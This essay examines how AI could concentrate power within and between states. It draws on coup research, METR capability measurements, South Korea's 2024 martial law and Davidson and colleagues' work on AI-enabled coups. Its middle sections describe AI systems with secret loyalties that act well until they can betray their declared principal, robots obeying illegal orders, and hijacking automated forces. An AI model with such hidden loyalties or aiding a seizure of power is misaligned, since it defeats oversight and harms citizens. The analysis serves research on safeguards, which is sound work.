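# How AI could concentrate political and military power in states and blocs

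## What keeps political power divided

Power becomes more concentrated when major decisions require the consent or cooperation of fewer people, as happened in the rise of dictators and empires. Rulers have always needed soldiers, officials, taxpayers and allies, who could withhold their help. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems may come to do part of what those people do, and rulers would then have to listen to fewer people.

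Within a state, power becomes concentrated when fewer people decide, as when a president no longer needs the legislature or a party leader no longer needs the central committee. Between states, it becomes concentrated when fewer governments decide, because one bloc can get its way without the others. A bloc is a state, or a group of states acting together, that competes with others for power. Its governing bloc is the people and institutions that control it at a given time. Either form of concentration can occur without the other. A dictator may face no check at home but have little influence abroad, while a country with free elections and independent courts may dominate its neighbours. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper on the consequences of very fast AI progress, recommends guarding against both forms by keeping the most capable AI systems available to many parties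 "within and across countries".

*Extreme power concentration*, by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, describes a world in which a handful of people make all the important decisions about the future. Power today is far less concentrated than that, though still unequal. Almost six billion people live in countries without free and fair elections, while over two billion live in electoral democracies. The largest national economy earns roughly a quarter of world output, and no company earns as much as 1%. 80,000 Hours points out that even a group that seized the most powerful government on Earth would still have to deal with other governments.

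Pluralism is the existence of independent parties, courts, media, firms and associations able to oppose the government. It helps keep power divided inside a state, but power can be divided without it. For example, a one-party state may have no court or newspaper free to object, but power is still divided if the leader needs a dozen colleagues to agree to major decisions.

### The arithmetic of loyalty

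*The Logic of Political Survival* (Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, 2003) gives the best-known account of why rulers need supporters. Its selectorate theory assumes that leaders want to stay in office, and it describes any political system with two numbers. The selectorate, S, is everyone from whom a leader could draw supporters. The winning coalition, W, is the supporters a leader must keep to stay in office. In a democracy, S is the electorate and W is roughly the number of voters it takes to win. In a military junta, S may be the officer corps and W a few generals. A one-party state with rigged elections combines a very large S with a very small W, because almost any loyal citizen could in principle join the inner circle but hardly anyone does. Both elected and unelected rulers can shrink W, for example when a prime minister rewrites the voting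 rules so that fewer votes are enough to win, or when a general purges his junta.

Suppose a ruler divides 100 units of revenue equally among the members of his coalition. Each member gets 2 units in a coalition of 50 and 20 units in a coalition of 5. A member who defects to a rival risks losing this income, because the rival may no longer need him after taking office and can choose a new coalition. If the rival draws it at random from a selectorate of 1,000, the defector's chance of a place is W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate, which is 5% for a coalition of 50 and 0.5% for a coalition of 5.

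The defector's expected share is 0.1 units in both cases, since 5 per cent of 2 units equals half a per cent of 20. (In symbols, with R for revenue, the chance W/S times the share R/W gives R/S, and W drops out.) But a defector gives up 2 units in the coalition of 50, or 20 times the expected share, and 20 units in the coalition of 5, or 200 times the expected share. This ratio equals S/W, so a ruler can make defection less attractive by cutting the coalition or enlarging the pool of possible replacements. The smaller coalition also costs less to hold, because matching the expected 0.1 takes 5 units for 50 people and half a unit for 5. The ruler can keep the rest or spend it on a pet project. This calculation leaves out whatever the rival pays at the moment of the takeover, which in the full theory forces the ruler to be more generous.

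The size of the coalition also matters to people outside it. Suppose the same 100 units could instead buy clean water worth 5 units to every resident. If the ruler needs fifty supporters, each would get only 2 units, so they prefer the water and the ruler builds a waterworks that serves everyone. If the ruler needs only five, each would get 20 units, so they prefer the payment. According to the theory, this is why governments with large coalitions spend more on public goods. It is also the reason to worry about anything that lets a ruler stay in power with a small coalition.

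The example's weak point is that it draws coalition members at random. A real plotter promises posts to particular people. A general with an armoured brigade gets a place in the coalition because the ruler needs his brigade, so he is not interchangeable with 999 others. A ruler therefore cannot simply choose a coalition of 5, because its minimum size depends on how many people it takes to fight, govern and collect money. AI could change that number.

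### Who removes dictators

Many dictators with a tiny circle of well-paid friends were overthrown, although this arithmetic suggests they should have been safe. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, the political scientist Milan Svolik listed every authoritarian leader who held office for at least a day between 1946 and 2008 and lost it by non-constitutional means. He excluded natural deaths, elections, votes by a ruling body and hereditary successions, since in those cases the leader may well have left willingly or on schedule. Of the remaining 316 leaders, he could clearly establish how 303 fell.

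| How the leader lost office | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Removal by regime insiders (coup d'état) | 205 | 68% |
| Popular uprising | 32 | 11% |
| Public pressure to democratise | 30 | 10% |
| Assassination | 20 | 7% |
| Foreign intervention | 16 | 5% |

Svolik defines a coup as the removal of a leader by anyone in the inner circle, the government or the repressive apparatus, uniformed or civilian. This includes Leonid Brezhnev's replacement of Nikita Khrushchev in 1964. Insiders removed more than three times as many leaders as uprisings and public pressure combined. Coups are still the most common way leaders leave office when he excludes those who ruled for less than a year.

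Svolik points out that a dictatorship has no independent authority to enforce agreements. A dictator may promise to share power with his allies, but no court will hold him to it, and their only real deterrent is the threat to replace him. Committees with fixed rules and regular meetings help the allies see early when he tries to grab more than the agreed share. If the deterrent fails several times in a row, the dictator may accumulate so much power that his allies can no longer stop him. Such rulers, whom Svolik calls established autocrats, usually lose power for reasons other than a revolt by their allies. A foreign army brought down Saddam Hussein, an uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and Joseph Stalin died of a stroke. Members of a small coalition have a great deal to lose, as selectorate theory has it, but a plot needs the agreement of only a few of them, and they have access to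 the palace and to weapons.

Crowds still matter. The categories record only who finally removed the ruler, and ministers sometimes do so because they fear mass protest. Rulers also make concessions to prevent uprisings, and the uprisings they prevent do not appear in the data. In Romania in December 1989, a rally of about 100,000 people turned against Nicolae Ceauşescu, and he ordered the security forces to disperse it. Protests spread across the country and succeeded because the army refused to keep using force. Within three days Ceauşescu was under arrest.

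The data end in 2008, before the Arab uprisings, and exclude democracies. 80,000 Hours notes that coups almost never happen in mature democracies. Within those limits, the count suggests that AI would matter most to an autocrat if it let him rule without his colleagues, who are a more common danger to him than crowds are. Using AI to control crowds better would address the less common danger.

### How much work AI can do in late 2026

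METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, produces the most widely cited measure of how much human work they can do. It times human experts on a set of tasks, has each model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating the model's success rate to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve predicts the model will succeed half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded values of 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026). METR's confidence interval for the Claude Opus 4.6 figure runs from 5 to 66 hours. The models had begun to solve the hardest tasks in the set, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable.

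Analysts disagree more about the exact lengths of models' time horizons than about the trend. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for noise in the human completion times might cut the leading models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the cut could be anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation tried, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

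METR compares its tasks to work for a new hire who knows nothing about the project. The tasks are self-contained, a computer can score them, and nearly all of them come from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, so a 12-hour horizon does not mean that a model can do a day and a half of somebody's job. Models do worse where success is a matter of judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) extended METR's tests in November 2026, and one new task was to design an evaluation that METR's own researchers would want to use. The researchers judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

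Figures from real workplaces are lower still, though they are rising. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's AI agents completed 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four- to eight-hour tasks. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

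Reliability is the larger gap for anyone who wants to replace people outright. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate does not measure dependable performance, and this matters particularly for tax offices and police forces. Naam estimates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that at 80% success, models manage real tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, against 4 hours for a leading model on METR's chart. The OpenAI figure includes his own upward adjustment for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. Specialists do familiar work much faster than the newcomers METR times, which explains part of the difference, but a large gap remains.

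None of these measurements cover physical work. A model's score on software tasks does not show whether a machine could guard a depot or arrest someone, and armies and police forces still consist mostly of people. 80,000 Hours cites a survey in which AI researchers gave even odds that AI could do every human task by 2047, but gave the automation of every occupation the same odds only by 2116. AI in late 2026 can do substantial parts of an office's work under supervision, but it cannot run a ministry, let alone a garrison. Still, a ruler needs to replace only enough people that the rest can no longer block orders by refusing to carry them out.

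### What rulers depend on

AI might make a ruler less dependent on others for force, administration, revenue, information and allies. Force matters most because the other four are of little use to a ruler whose troops have changed sides. Autonomous weapons might obey orders that human soldiers, like Ceauşescu's, could refuse. This is why people fear an AI-enabled coup, in which a small group illegitimately seizes power using AI in place of the human supporters it would once have needed.

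The people who carry out a government's plans can also block them, though less openly. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak. Anyone who needs a workforce that large has to persuade it that the work is at least acceptable. Officials can delay an order, leak it or lose the file. A government that replaces them with AI systems relies instead on the people who maintain the systems and supply the chips and electricity. Whether that weakens the check on its power depends on whether those people are fewer, or easier to control, than the officials were.

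Taxpayers have leverage over the state because their work pays for it. They would have less if the money came from a few AI companies, much as citizens have less in a rentier state, which gets most of its income from sources, such as oil, that don't depend on their work. Rulers also need informers, censors and honest subordinates to learn what is going on, and citizens need sources of information outside the government's control before they can act together against it.

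A bloc depends on its allies roughly as a ruler depends on supporters. Even a strong state uses foreign bases, buys components abroad and needs other governments to enforce its sanctions, and each of these partners can ask for something in return. A bloc that used AI to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination, would no longer have to bargain with them.

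## Replacing soldiers and officials with AI

A plotter needs few active helpers to carry out a coup. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey (now Benin) in 1967, and ten carried out the Ghanaian coup of 1981, as Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) note in *AI-Enabled Coups*, a study of how a small group might use AI to seize power. The rest of the army only had to stand aside, but thousands of armed people had to decide within hours, on unreliable news, whether to join in, resist or stay in barracks. If obedient machines replaced those people, a plotter would no longer depend on their decisions.

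### Why soldiers wait to see who is winning

In *Seizing Power* (2014), the political scientist Naunihal Singh asks why about half of all coups fail. He drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants and on data about 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000. Officers in Ghana told him that their political views had little to do with which side they took. They wanted to be on the winning side and to keep their soldiers from fighting comrades, so they tried to guess what other officers would do. Singh therefore treats a coup as a coordination game, in which each person does best by making the same choice as everyone else.

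Suppose two battalion commanders must choose sides in a coup at the same moment, and one favours the coup while the other opposes it. If both join, the sympathiser gains 3 units and the opponent 2. If both stay loyal, the sympathiser gains 2 and the opponent 3. If they choose different sides, their battalions fight and both get nothing. Let q be a commander's estimate of the chance that the other will join. The sympathiser expects 3q from joining and 2(1 − q) from staying loyal, so he joins only if q is above 40%. The opponent expects 2q from joining and 3(1 − q) from staying loyal, so he joins only if q is above 60%. Either commander will therefore take the side he likes less if he is more than 60% sure that the other will take it.

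Coup plotters hurry to the radio station to announce that they have already won because, if enough officers believe the announcement, it comes true. Generals succeed more often than captains because they are better placed to make others believe it. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach 2017) recounts Singh's example of the Soviet coup of August 1991, in which the junta had more force than Boris Yeltsin's side. Yeltsin's supporters spread the story that officers and soldiers were deserting the junta in great numbers. The junta's members came to doubt that their troops would obey and called off the attack on parliament.

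Orbach objects that seven of Singh's eight case studies come from Ghana and that people's convictions matter more elsewhere. In February 1936, Japanese rebels lost any chance of support when the emperor, whom their own soldiers considered divine, condemned them. Beth Rabinowitz, in The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, adds that the plotters of a 1967 coup in Ghana controlled the news and still failed, because officers loyal to the government arrested them. In Turkey in 2016, plotters held a television station, but President Erdoğan reached the public through an aide's phone and crowds surrounded the tanks. Loyalty and civilian resistance probably matter more than Singh allows. If so, a plotter has to overcome people's principles as well as their doubts about his chances.

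Someone with a force built to obey only him would know how many units he had before he tried to seize power. Human officers who saw those units moving would have better reason to think he would win, so automating part of an army could also change how the human part behaves.

### Forty minutes in Seoul

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, which had the constitutional right to demand that he lift it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes how individual officers slowed him down. Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused three times to let the troops' helicopters cross Seoul's airspace because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for. This delayed them by 40 minutes. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun had orders to bring lawmakers out of the building, but he told his troops to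 wait on the far side of a bridge. By 01:02, enough lawmakers had reached the chamber to vote to end martial law.

Yoon also wanted to seize the servers of the National Election Commission. Seven legal officers at the military command responsible for the seizure objected that it would be unlawful. According to The Korea Times (2024), the soldiers sent to take the servers stalled after arriving, for example by eating instant noodles at a nearby convenience store, and nobody removed a server.

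Others obeyed. Soldiers at the election commission took the duty officers' phones and photographed the computer system. The national police chief, Cho Ji-ho, sent officers to block access to the Assembly, although Won credits him with ignoring an order to arrest lawmakers. Newsday reported that the Constitutional Court later removed him for carrying out orders he knew to be unlawful.

The same court removed Yoon in April 2025. Its judgment, in Asia Business Daily's *Full Text of Constitutional Court Ruling*, attributes the Assembly's quick vote to citizens' resistance and to soldiers and police carrying out their duties passively. In February 2026, a criminal court sentenced Yoon to life imprisonment for insurrection, and WFTV's *South Korea's top court overturns charges against ex-prime minister* reports that he has appealed. The trial judges did not think his plan was highly sophisticated,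 according to Just Security's *The Judicial Reckoning for the Abuse of Presidential Power in Korea*, so a better-prepared president might have got further. Still, the vote depended on whether lawmakers could gather before troops cleared the building, and the lost 40 minutes directly affected whether they could.

The refusals came from an airspace controller, a field commander and several lawyers, each acting separately, and Yoon could not have known in advance who would refuse. Software that approved flights would have applied whatever rule its designers gave it.

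### Singular loyalty

Davidson and colleagues assume AI far more capable than that of 2026. It outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and can control robots that fully replace soldiers. They identify three features of such AI that would make coups easier. The first is singular loyalty, which means that an AI system is openly designed to obey one office-holder instead of the law or an institution.

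A head of state, a senior commander or the chief executive of an AI company could openly arrange for the AI systems that replace soldiers and officials to obey them. In one scenario, an army buys robot soldiers during a confrontation with a rival power. The head of state argues that the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and his orders, but in the rush nobody decides what the robots should do when the two conflict. When he gives an illegal order, some of the robots carry it out. In another scenario, a popular president replaces civil servants with AI systems that put his directives first and make only minimal legal checks, and the courts allow it.

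A leader planning a military takeover would have to automate enough units to hold the capital and deter the rest. Controlling the government would require automating the offices that could obstruct him. Afterwards he could use AI workers to break strikes and even to replace the allies who had helped him, so he might need almost nobody's support to stay in power.

People can detect and oppose a leader's plan to replace soldiers and officials with AI loyal only to that leader. Legislators, judges, officers and suppliers can read the command rules and object before anyone delivers the machines. Human units may resist if automation is only partial, and technicians who repair, arm and recharge the robots can walk out. The leader therefore needs either a crisis that rushes everyone's decisions or enough political strength to override opponents.

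### Secret loyalty

A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a person or group other than its declared principal. Like a spy, the system would do its job well until it had an opportunity to betray its employer. Davidson and colleagues think an executive at a leading AI company is the person most likely to create one, because executives have wide control over how their systems are built. A government official, a senior employee or a foreign intelligence service might also try.

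Before AI with a hidden loyalty could threaten a state, AI would have to do most of the research that produces new AI, because in a company full of human researchers, many people might notice the tampering and report it. Armies or ministries would also have to rely on the resulting systems for important work. A compromised system could help build its successors and pass the loyalty on to them long before any army considered buying them. By then, the supplier might also know far more about hiding a loyalty than the buyer knew about detecting one.

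Researchers have trained models to hide their aims, but Davidson and colleagues judged in 2025 that such deception was basic and easy to discover, and that nobody could yet add a sophisticated secret loyalty to a prominent model without coworkers noticing. Detection may improve along with concealment. In an experiment they cite, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. Teams with access to the training data succeeded, but a team that could only question the model did not. An auditor's chances therefore depend heavily on how much access the company gives, which a law or contract can set.

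### Exclusive access

Exclusive access means a few people can use a powerful AI capability while others lack anything comparable. Company executives and senior officials are best placed to get it, because they can demand unrestricted versions of a model by citing productivity or national security. Once AI can do AI research, fewer employees will need access to the best models.

Davidson and colleagues estimate that by 2030 the largest AI company might have computers capable of about 10²³ operations a second. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, so the company could run the equivalent of between a million and ten billion human workers. This assumes that AI needs no more computation than a brain does for the same work, which is unproven. They also cite Davidson's forecast of a 40% chance that AI will make three years' worth of progress in the four months after AI research becomes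 fully automatic. If that happened, a company with a four-month lead would be ahead by roughly the gap between GPT-2 and ChatGPT.

Such a lead would be useful even without an automated army, because a leader could use it in ordinary politics, for example to look for legal loopholes or plan campaigns. If the army were automated, someone with much better hacking tools than anyone else could take over its weapons. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* points out that a cyber-attack on an automated force can give the attacker control of the weapons, whereas conventional attacks only destroy them. A company might also secretly build a private robot army, but only if it already had automated factories.

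The secret army seems the least likely of these, since factories need land, power and materials that other people supply. Rivals are a more general obstacle. Training a model to a given standard becomes about three times cheaper each year, so groups with less money can often match the leaders a year or two later. More than twenty organisations have trained models near the frontier since 2020, compared with four in the previous two decades. Davidson and colleagues still expect fewer leading projects, because costs at the frontier are rising and governments may centralise development. They also admit that the value of superhuman strategy is hard to judge. A million extra campaign advisers may not win many more votes, even though a million extra engineers would clearly speed up a project.

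### Coups and the gradual removal of checks

In a military coup, armed people seize the government all at once. An elected leader can gain similar control over several years by removing the checks on his power one at a time, often with some legal authority for each step. Political scientists call this backsliding. Coups are rare in mature democracies, but backsliding has occurred in relatively mature ones, and Davidson and colleagues cite Venezuela, Hungary and Poland. In an established democracy, backsliding therefore deserves at least as much attention as a coup carried out with military robots.

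AI could help a leader concentrate power well before it could replace an infantryman. Governments usually have more legal powers than they have staff to exercise. A tax authority, for instance, may be entitled to audit every newspaper owner and opposition donor but have enough inspectors for only a few. With cheap AI labour, it could audit them all while leaving the government's friends alone. The leader could then automate bodies that check his power, such as an electoral commission. He might finally dissolve the legislature, which Davidson and colleagues would call an executive coup. None of these steps would require military AI.

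Refusal is a weaker safeguard here than it was in Seoul. Yoon's order was sudden and shocking, and an officer could see something was wrong. An instruction to open one more tax audit would look routine to a clerk or a law-abiding AI system. The abuse is visible only in the pattern across many such instructions, so someone independent has to keep and read the records.

Autocrats can use the same methods to secure power they already hold. Insiders overthrow more dictators than crowds do, as Svolik's count showed, so replacing ambitious generals with obedient machines would be particularly valuable to a dictator. He would face few objections from courts or journalists. But he would also have to trust whoever built and maintained the machines, and machines secretly loyal to one of those people would be as dangerous to him as a disloyal general.

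### Armies, offices and restricted models in late 2026

No state has a force of the kind Davidson and colleagues describe. When they wrote in 2025, military AI only followed instructions, and human operators were responsible for its legality. Incentives could change this. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that commanders will come to see AI as faster and perhaps cheaper than human operators, and that failing to adopt it may look irresponsible. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) hypothesizes that wars outside the great-power rivalry could also make governments more willing to give AI more autonomy and access, but says this still needs testing.

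Government offices have gone further than armies in handing work to AI, and the AI does not have to be very capable to do harm there. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) compares AI systems that have helped governments control people under different political regimes. It finds the same features in democracies and autocracies, including excessive reliance on automation, the merging of large databases and gaps in oversight. The systems were not necessarily accurate or advanced. Officials can thus keep their jobs while software makes the decisions and nobody is held accountable for those decisions. However, *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that AI might also improve record-keeping and reduce corruption. Good records make an improper order harder to deny.

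Exclusive access already exists in a mild form. In 2026 Anthropic judged its model Claude Mythos too dangerous for general release because it could find and exploit software flaws by itself. The company limited access to its own staff, a few customers and the partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that let firms such as Apple, Google and JPMorgan Chase use the model to repair their own systems. The UK's AI Security Institute also tested the model.

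This was far from a plot, because many of the users were large and independent of one another, they had the model for defensive work, and competitors could expect to catch up. Davidson and colleagues had recommended giving dangerous cyber capabilities to defenders first. But one private company decided who counted as a defender, and no law set the criteria. If a future model had a much longer lead, a similar list would determine which ministries, parties and armed services could protect themselves against the model's users.

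### Obstacles for a plotter

The shortage of robots is the strongest objection at present. Holding a capital means guarding buildings, searching people and repairing equipment, which software alone cannot do. Davidson and colleagues cite a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs about $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But even cheap robots would have to work in places that people are trying to defend. The historical coups with a few dozen soldiers suggest that a small force could be enough, but only while everybody else held back. For now, the shortage rules out a robot coup but not backsliding.

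Armies also test what they buy. Testing should catch a crude design that puts one person above the law, since inspectors can stage an illegal order and watch how the system responds. It helps less if war is close and generals want the machines quickly. Tests may also miss a secret loyalty, particularly if only the supplier understands the system well enough to examine it.

Rival agencies could use rival models, so that a plotter who controlled the army's AI would still face the police's. This would restore some of the uncertainty that defeats human plotters. However, two agencies with different contractors may depend on the same AI developer. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) cites a finding that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google together had 88% of the market for language models that businesses use through a programming interface. That figure covers businesses rather than armies, and three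 developers are much better than one, but with a market this concentrated, a fault or hidden loyalty in one developer's models could appear in many places at once.

An AI system trained to follow the law might also refuse an unlawful order, and an army of such systems might be harder to subvert than a human one. The officers Singh describes joined the side they expected to win because they feared the consequences of losing. An AI system need not have a career, a family or a fear of prison, so a plotter could not win it over by announcing that the coup had already succeeded.

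But someone must first decide what counts as unlawful, and humans find that difficult. Yoon had his international press secretary draft a statement defending martial law as legal. One court acquitted him of abuse of power for this, holding that presidential secretaries had to do their jobs even if the instruction rested on false information. In April 2026 an appeals court disagreed, ruling that officials need not follow unlawful or unjust instructions, according to The Korea Herald's *Yoon Suk Yeol's sentence rises to 7 years in prison on appeal*. A weapon might have only seconds to decide such a question, which the judges had months to consider, and its commander could feed it false information about what was happening.

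Davidson and colleagues consider several ways to settle cases where the rules are unclear, and someone could exploit each of them. If the machines follow the intentions of whoever wrote their rules, those people gain too much power. A committee that interprets the rules could stage a coup of its own. If the machines rely on the text alone, a clever lawyer may find a loophole that a human soldier would reject. Copies of one model would also tend to make the same mistake, while the officers in Seoul reached their decisions separately.

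Commanders may not want machines that can refuse orders. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* asks whether AI that controls dangerous weapons can be allowed to disobey orders, as humans can. It argues that if disobedience would be too risky, one must question whether to build such weapons at all.

### Safeguards and the cost of sharing

The main safeguards that Davidson and colleagues propose correspond to the three risk factors as follows.

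| Risk factor | Safeguards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Singular loyalty | Systems that obey the law and not a person; command rules that stop any one person from directing enough weapons for a coup | The law is often unclear, and a leader may suspend the rules in a crisis |
| Secret loyalty | Independent audits with access to training data; several suppliers of military AI, using models from different developers | Auditors may know less than the developer, and suppliers may share a model |
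| Exclusive access | Shared access for employees, auditors, legislators and, where it is safe, the public; disclosure of what unreleased models can do | Each additional user could leak, steal or misuse the capability |

An army could split command in two ways. It could keep its present hierarchy, with junior officers each in charge of a few machines, so that a general would still have to give orders through them. Or it could let a large group of machines act together but require several officers to approve the group's orders, possibly with a court able to veto those orders. Davidson and colleagues also suggest a remote off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's own judgment. The switch would need the same protection as the weapons, because a plotter who controlled it could disable the machines that opposed him.

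A leader strong enough to stage a coup may be strong enough to abolish these rules beforehand. Davidson and colleagues reply that many people would seize power only if an easy opportunity appeared, so even removable obstacles would prevent some attempts. This is persuasive about opportunists, but much less so about a determined president with a loyal legislature. Some obstacles are also hard to remove alone. For example, a government cannot rewrite a supplier's terms of service, though it can pressure the supplier, as the Pentagon did in its 2026 dispute with Anthropic over military use.

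Sharing access is the most awkward safeguard because it replaces one danger with another. Someone who has sole use of a tool for designing weapons may be able to take over the country, but if a million people can use it, some of them will be terrorists or foreign agents. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) concludes that neither concentrated nor wide access is automatically safe, and that the outcome depends on accountability and on who can contest decisions.

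Davidson and colleagues therefore recommend different limits on access to different AI capabilities. They would share political strategy widely, since rival parties can use it against each other and it is unlikely to cause mass casualties. Hacking tools would go first to the people who protect critical systems, and several parties would monitor how they use them. Others would get the tools once the worst security flaws had been fixed. Employees and outside auditors would get the best tools for AI research, so that no executive could hide a loyalty in an AI system from them. Only a small number of people would have access to weapons design, and more than one branch of government would oversee it.

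Governments worried about misuse may prefer to merge the leading AI companies into one secure national project. That could make theft harder and slow the race between companies, but it would also leave the armed forces with a single supplier and auditors with no comparable models of their own. If a government merges the companies anyway, Davidson and colleagues want courts and legislators to oversee the project, several companies to sell access to its models, and the legislature to approve the appointment and removal of its leaders.

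## Paying for government without taxing workers

A ruler who replaced soldiers and officials with machines would still have to pay for the machines, and today most government money comes from people who work. In the 2024 fiscal year, payroll taxes supplied about 35% of US federal revenue and personal income taxes about 49%, according to the Congressional Budget Office. Some of the income tax falls on dividends and capital gains, but most personal income is wages, so taxes on labour probably supplied well over half of the total. Taxes on company profits supplied about 11%.

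A government that taxes workers loses money when they strike, emigrate or hide their earnings, so it has a reason to keep them productive and reasonably content. That reason would weaken if AI produced most of the country's output.

### Why states educate and consult their citizens

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) draws on the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that states became more responsive because they needed things from their people. Governments that wanted skilled workers and motivated mass armies had reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan invested in education and the rule of law while they were still autocracies, and about two generations later both were democracies. Voting also makes governments responsive, but Kulveit and colleagues think the state's practical need for its people may matter more.

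"Gradual Disempowerment" describes how people could lose influence as AI takes over their work in the economy, culture and government. For the state, this might begin with companies replacing workers because AI is cheaper. Wages, which have stayed near 60% of US output for over a century, would shrink as a share of income, and the government would come to rely on taxing AI profits. A technical college would no longer pay for itself through its graduates' taxes, and a general strike would barely reduce government revenue. Ministers could then cut schools or civil liberties with little loss of revenue. Governments that hesitated would worry about falling behind their rivals, and AI companies would lobby them to move faster.

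Nobody has to plan this, and rulers might not benefit for long. Kulveit and colleagues describe a country that still holds elections but where AI systems draft the laws, advise ministers and carry out policy, so politicians lose control along with voters.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine's essay series *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) argues that governments and companies look after ordinary people because those people bring in money and can threaten their rulers' hold on power. AI would remove the first reason if it replaced workers, and weaken the second if it strengthened the police and army. Drago and Laine dispute the objection that some jobs, such as teaching, are safe because customers will always want a human. They say parents may well want human teachers, but the state would have no financial reason to fund the schools.

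Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, expects that if elites no longer needed workers, they would have reason to undo public education and no reason to support a basic income. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and it would require AI and robots that can do nearly everything people do.

A government could not make up the lost revenue by taxing the remaining workers harder. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, cite a formula by the economists Korinek and Lockwood for the most a government can raise from labour, as a share of national output:

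(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

Here α is the share of income that goes to owners of capital, and ε measures how strongly the taxable labour base responds to taxes. If ε is 0.5, the maximum is about 46% of output when capital owners receive 40% of income, but less than 10% when they receive 90%.

### A budget of 100

Suppose a ruler collects 100 units of revenue and is deciding whether to repress his citizens. If he does, he can ignore their demands and save 15 on public services, but he must spend 10 on police and prisons. People also work less or leave, so he loses a quarter of his revenue from labour.

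| | Labour supplies 80 | Labour supplies 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Saving on public services | +15 | +15 |
| Cost of repression | −10 | −10 |
| Lost revenue from labour | −20 | −2.5 |
| Result for the ruler | −15 | +2.5 |

He breaks even when labour supplies 20, since a quarter of 20 equals the 5 he gains on the other two items. If cheaper surveillance cut the cost of repression to 5, he would break even at 40.

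The result depends on the amount workers pay in tax, not on their share of the budget. Suppose AI adds another 100 units of revenue while workers still pay 80. Repression would still leave the ruler 15 units worse off. The extra revenue makes it easier for him to afford repression if he wants it for other reasons, but also easier to afford good public services. Repression becomes profitable only if AI shrinks the revenue from labour, which an AI boom that left wages intact would not do.

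The example leaves out votes, law and conscience. A government that cut services might lose the next election, a court might order it to restore them, and a ruler might refuse to hurt people for money. If the prospect of losing revenue no longer deterred repression, preventing it would depend on these other restraints.

### Evidence from oil states

The closest precedent is the rentier state that lives on oil. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997, measuring oil by fuel exports as a share of national output and democracy on a scale from 0 to 10. It allowed for income, the Muslim share of the population, membership of the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and how democratic each state had been five years earlier. States that relied more on oil exports tended to become less democratic. Oil lowered the democracy score of a state as reliant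 on it as Angola, Nigeria or Kuwait by about 1.5 points.

Oil did more harm in poor countries. For a country of 20 million people with no previous oil exports, Ross's model predicts that a field exporting $10 billion of oil a year would lower the score by 0.93 points if income per head started at $800, but by only 0.16 points if it started at $8,000.

Taxes seem to explain part of oil's effect on democracy. States that relied more on personal and corporate taxes were more democratic, and the estimated effect of oil shrank by 17% when Ross controlled for this reliance. It shrank by 6% when he controlled for military spending, his measure of repression. Most of the effect therefore came from something else, or from taxation and repression that his data captured poorly.

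Comparing countries can mislead because oil states may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo (2007), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries from before they became major producers, in some cases from the early nineteenth century. They checked whether each country became less democratic as oil or minerals supplied more of the government's revenue, and whether it fell behind similar countries in democracy if those countries lacked such resources. They compared Venezuela with neighbouring Colombia, which was also poor and authoritarian when Venezuela found oil in 1917. They found that resource income had no general effect on democracy, good or bad.

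Ross found a hint of this in his own study. He reports in a footnote that oil was no longer statistically significant once he controlled for each country's permanent characteristics, and so compared each country only with itself over time.

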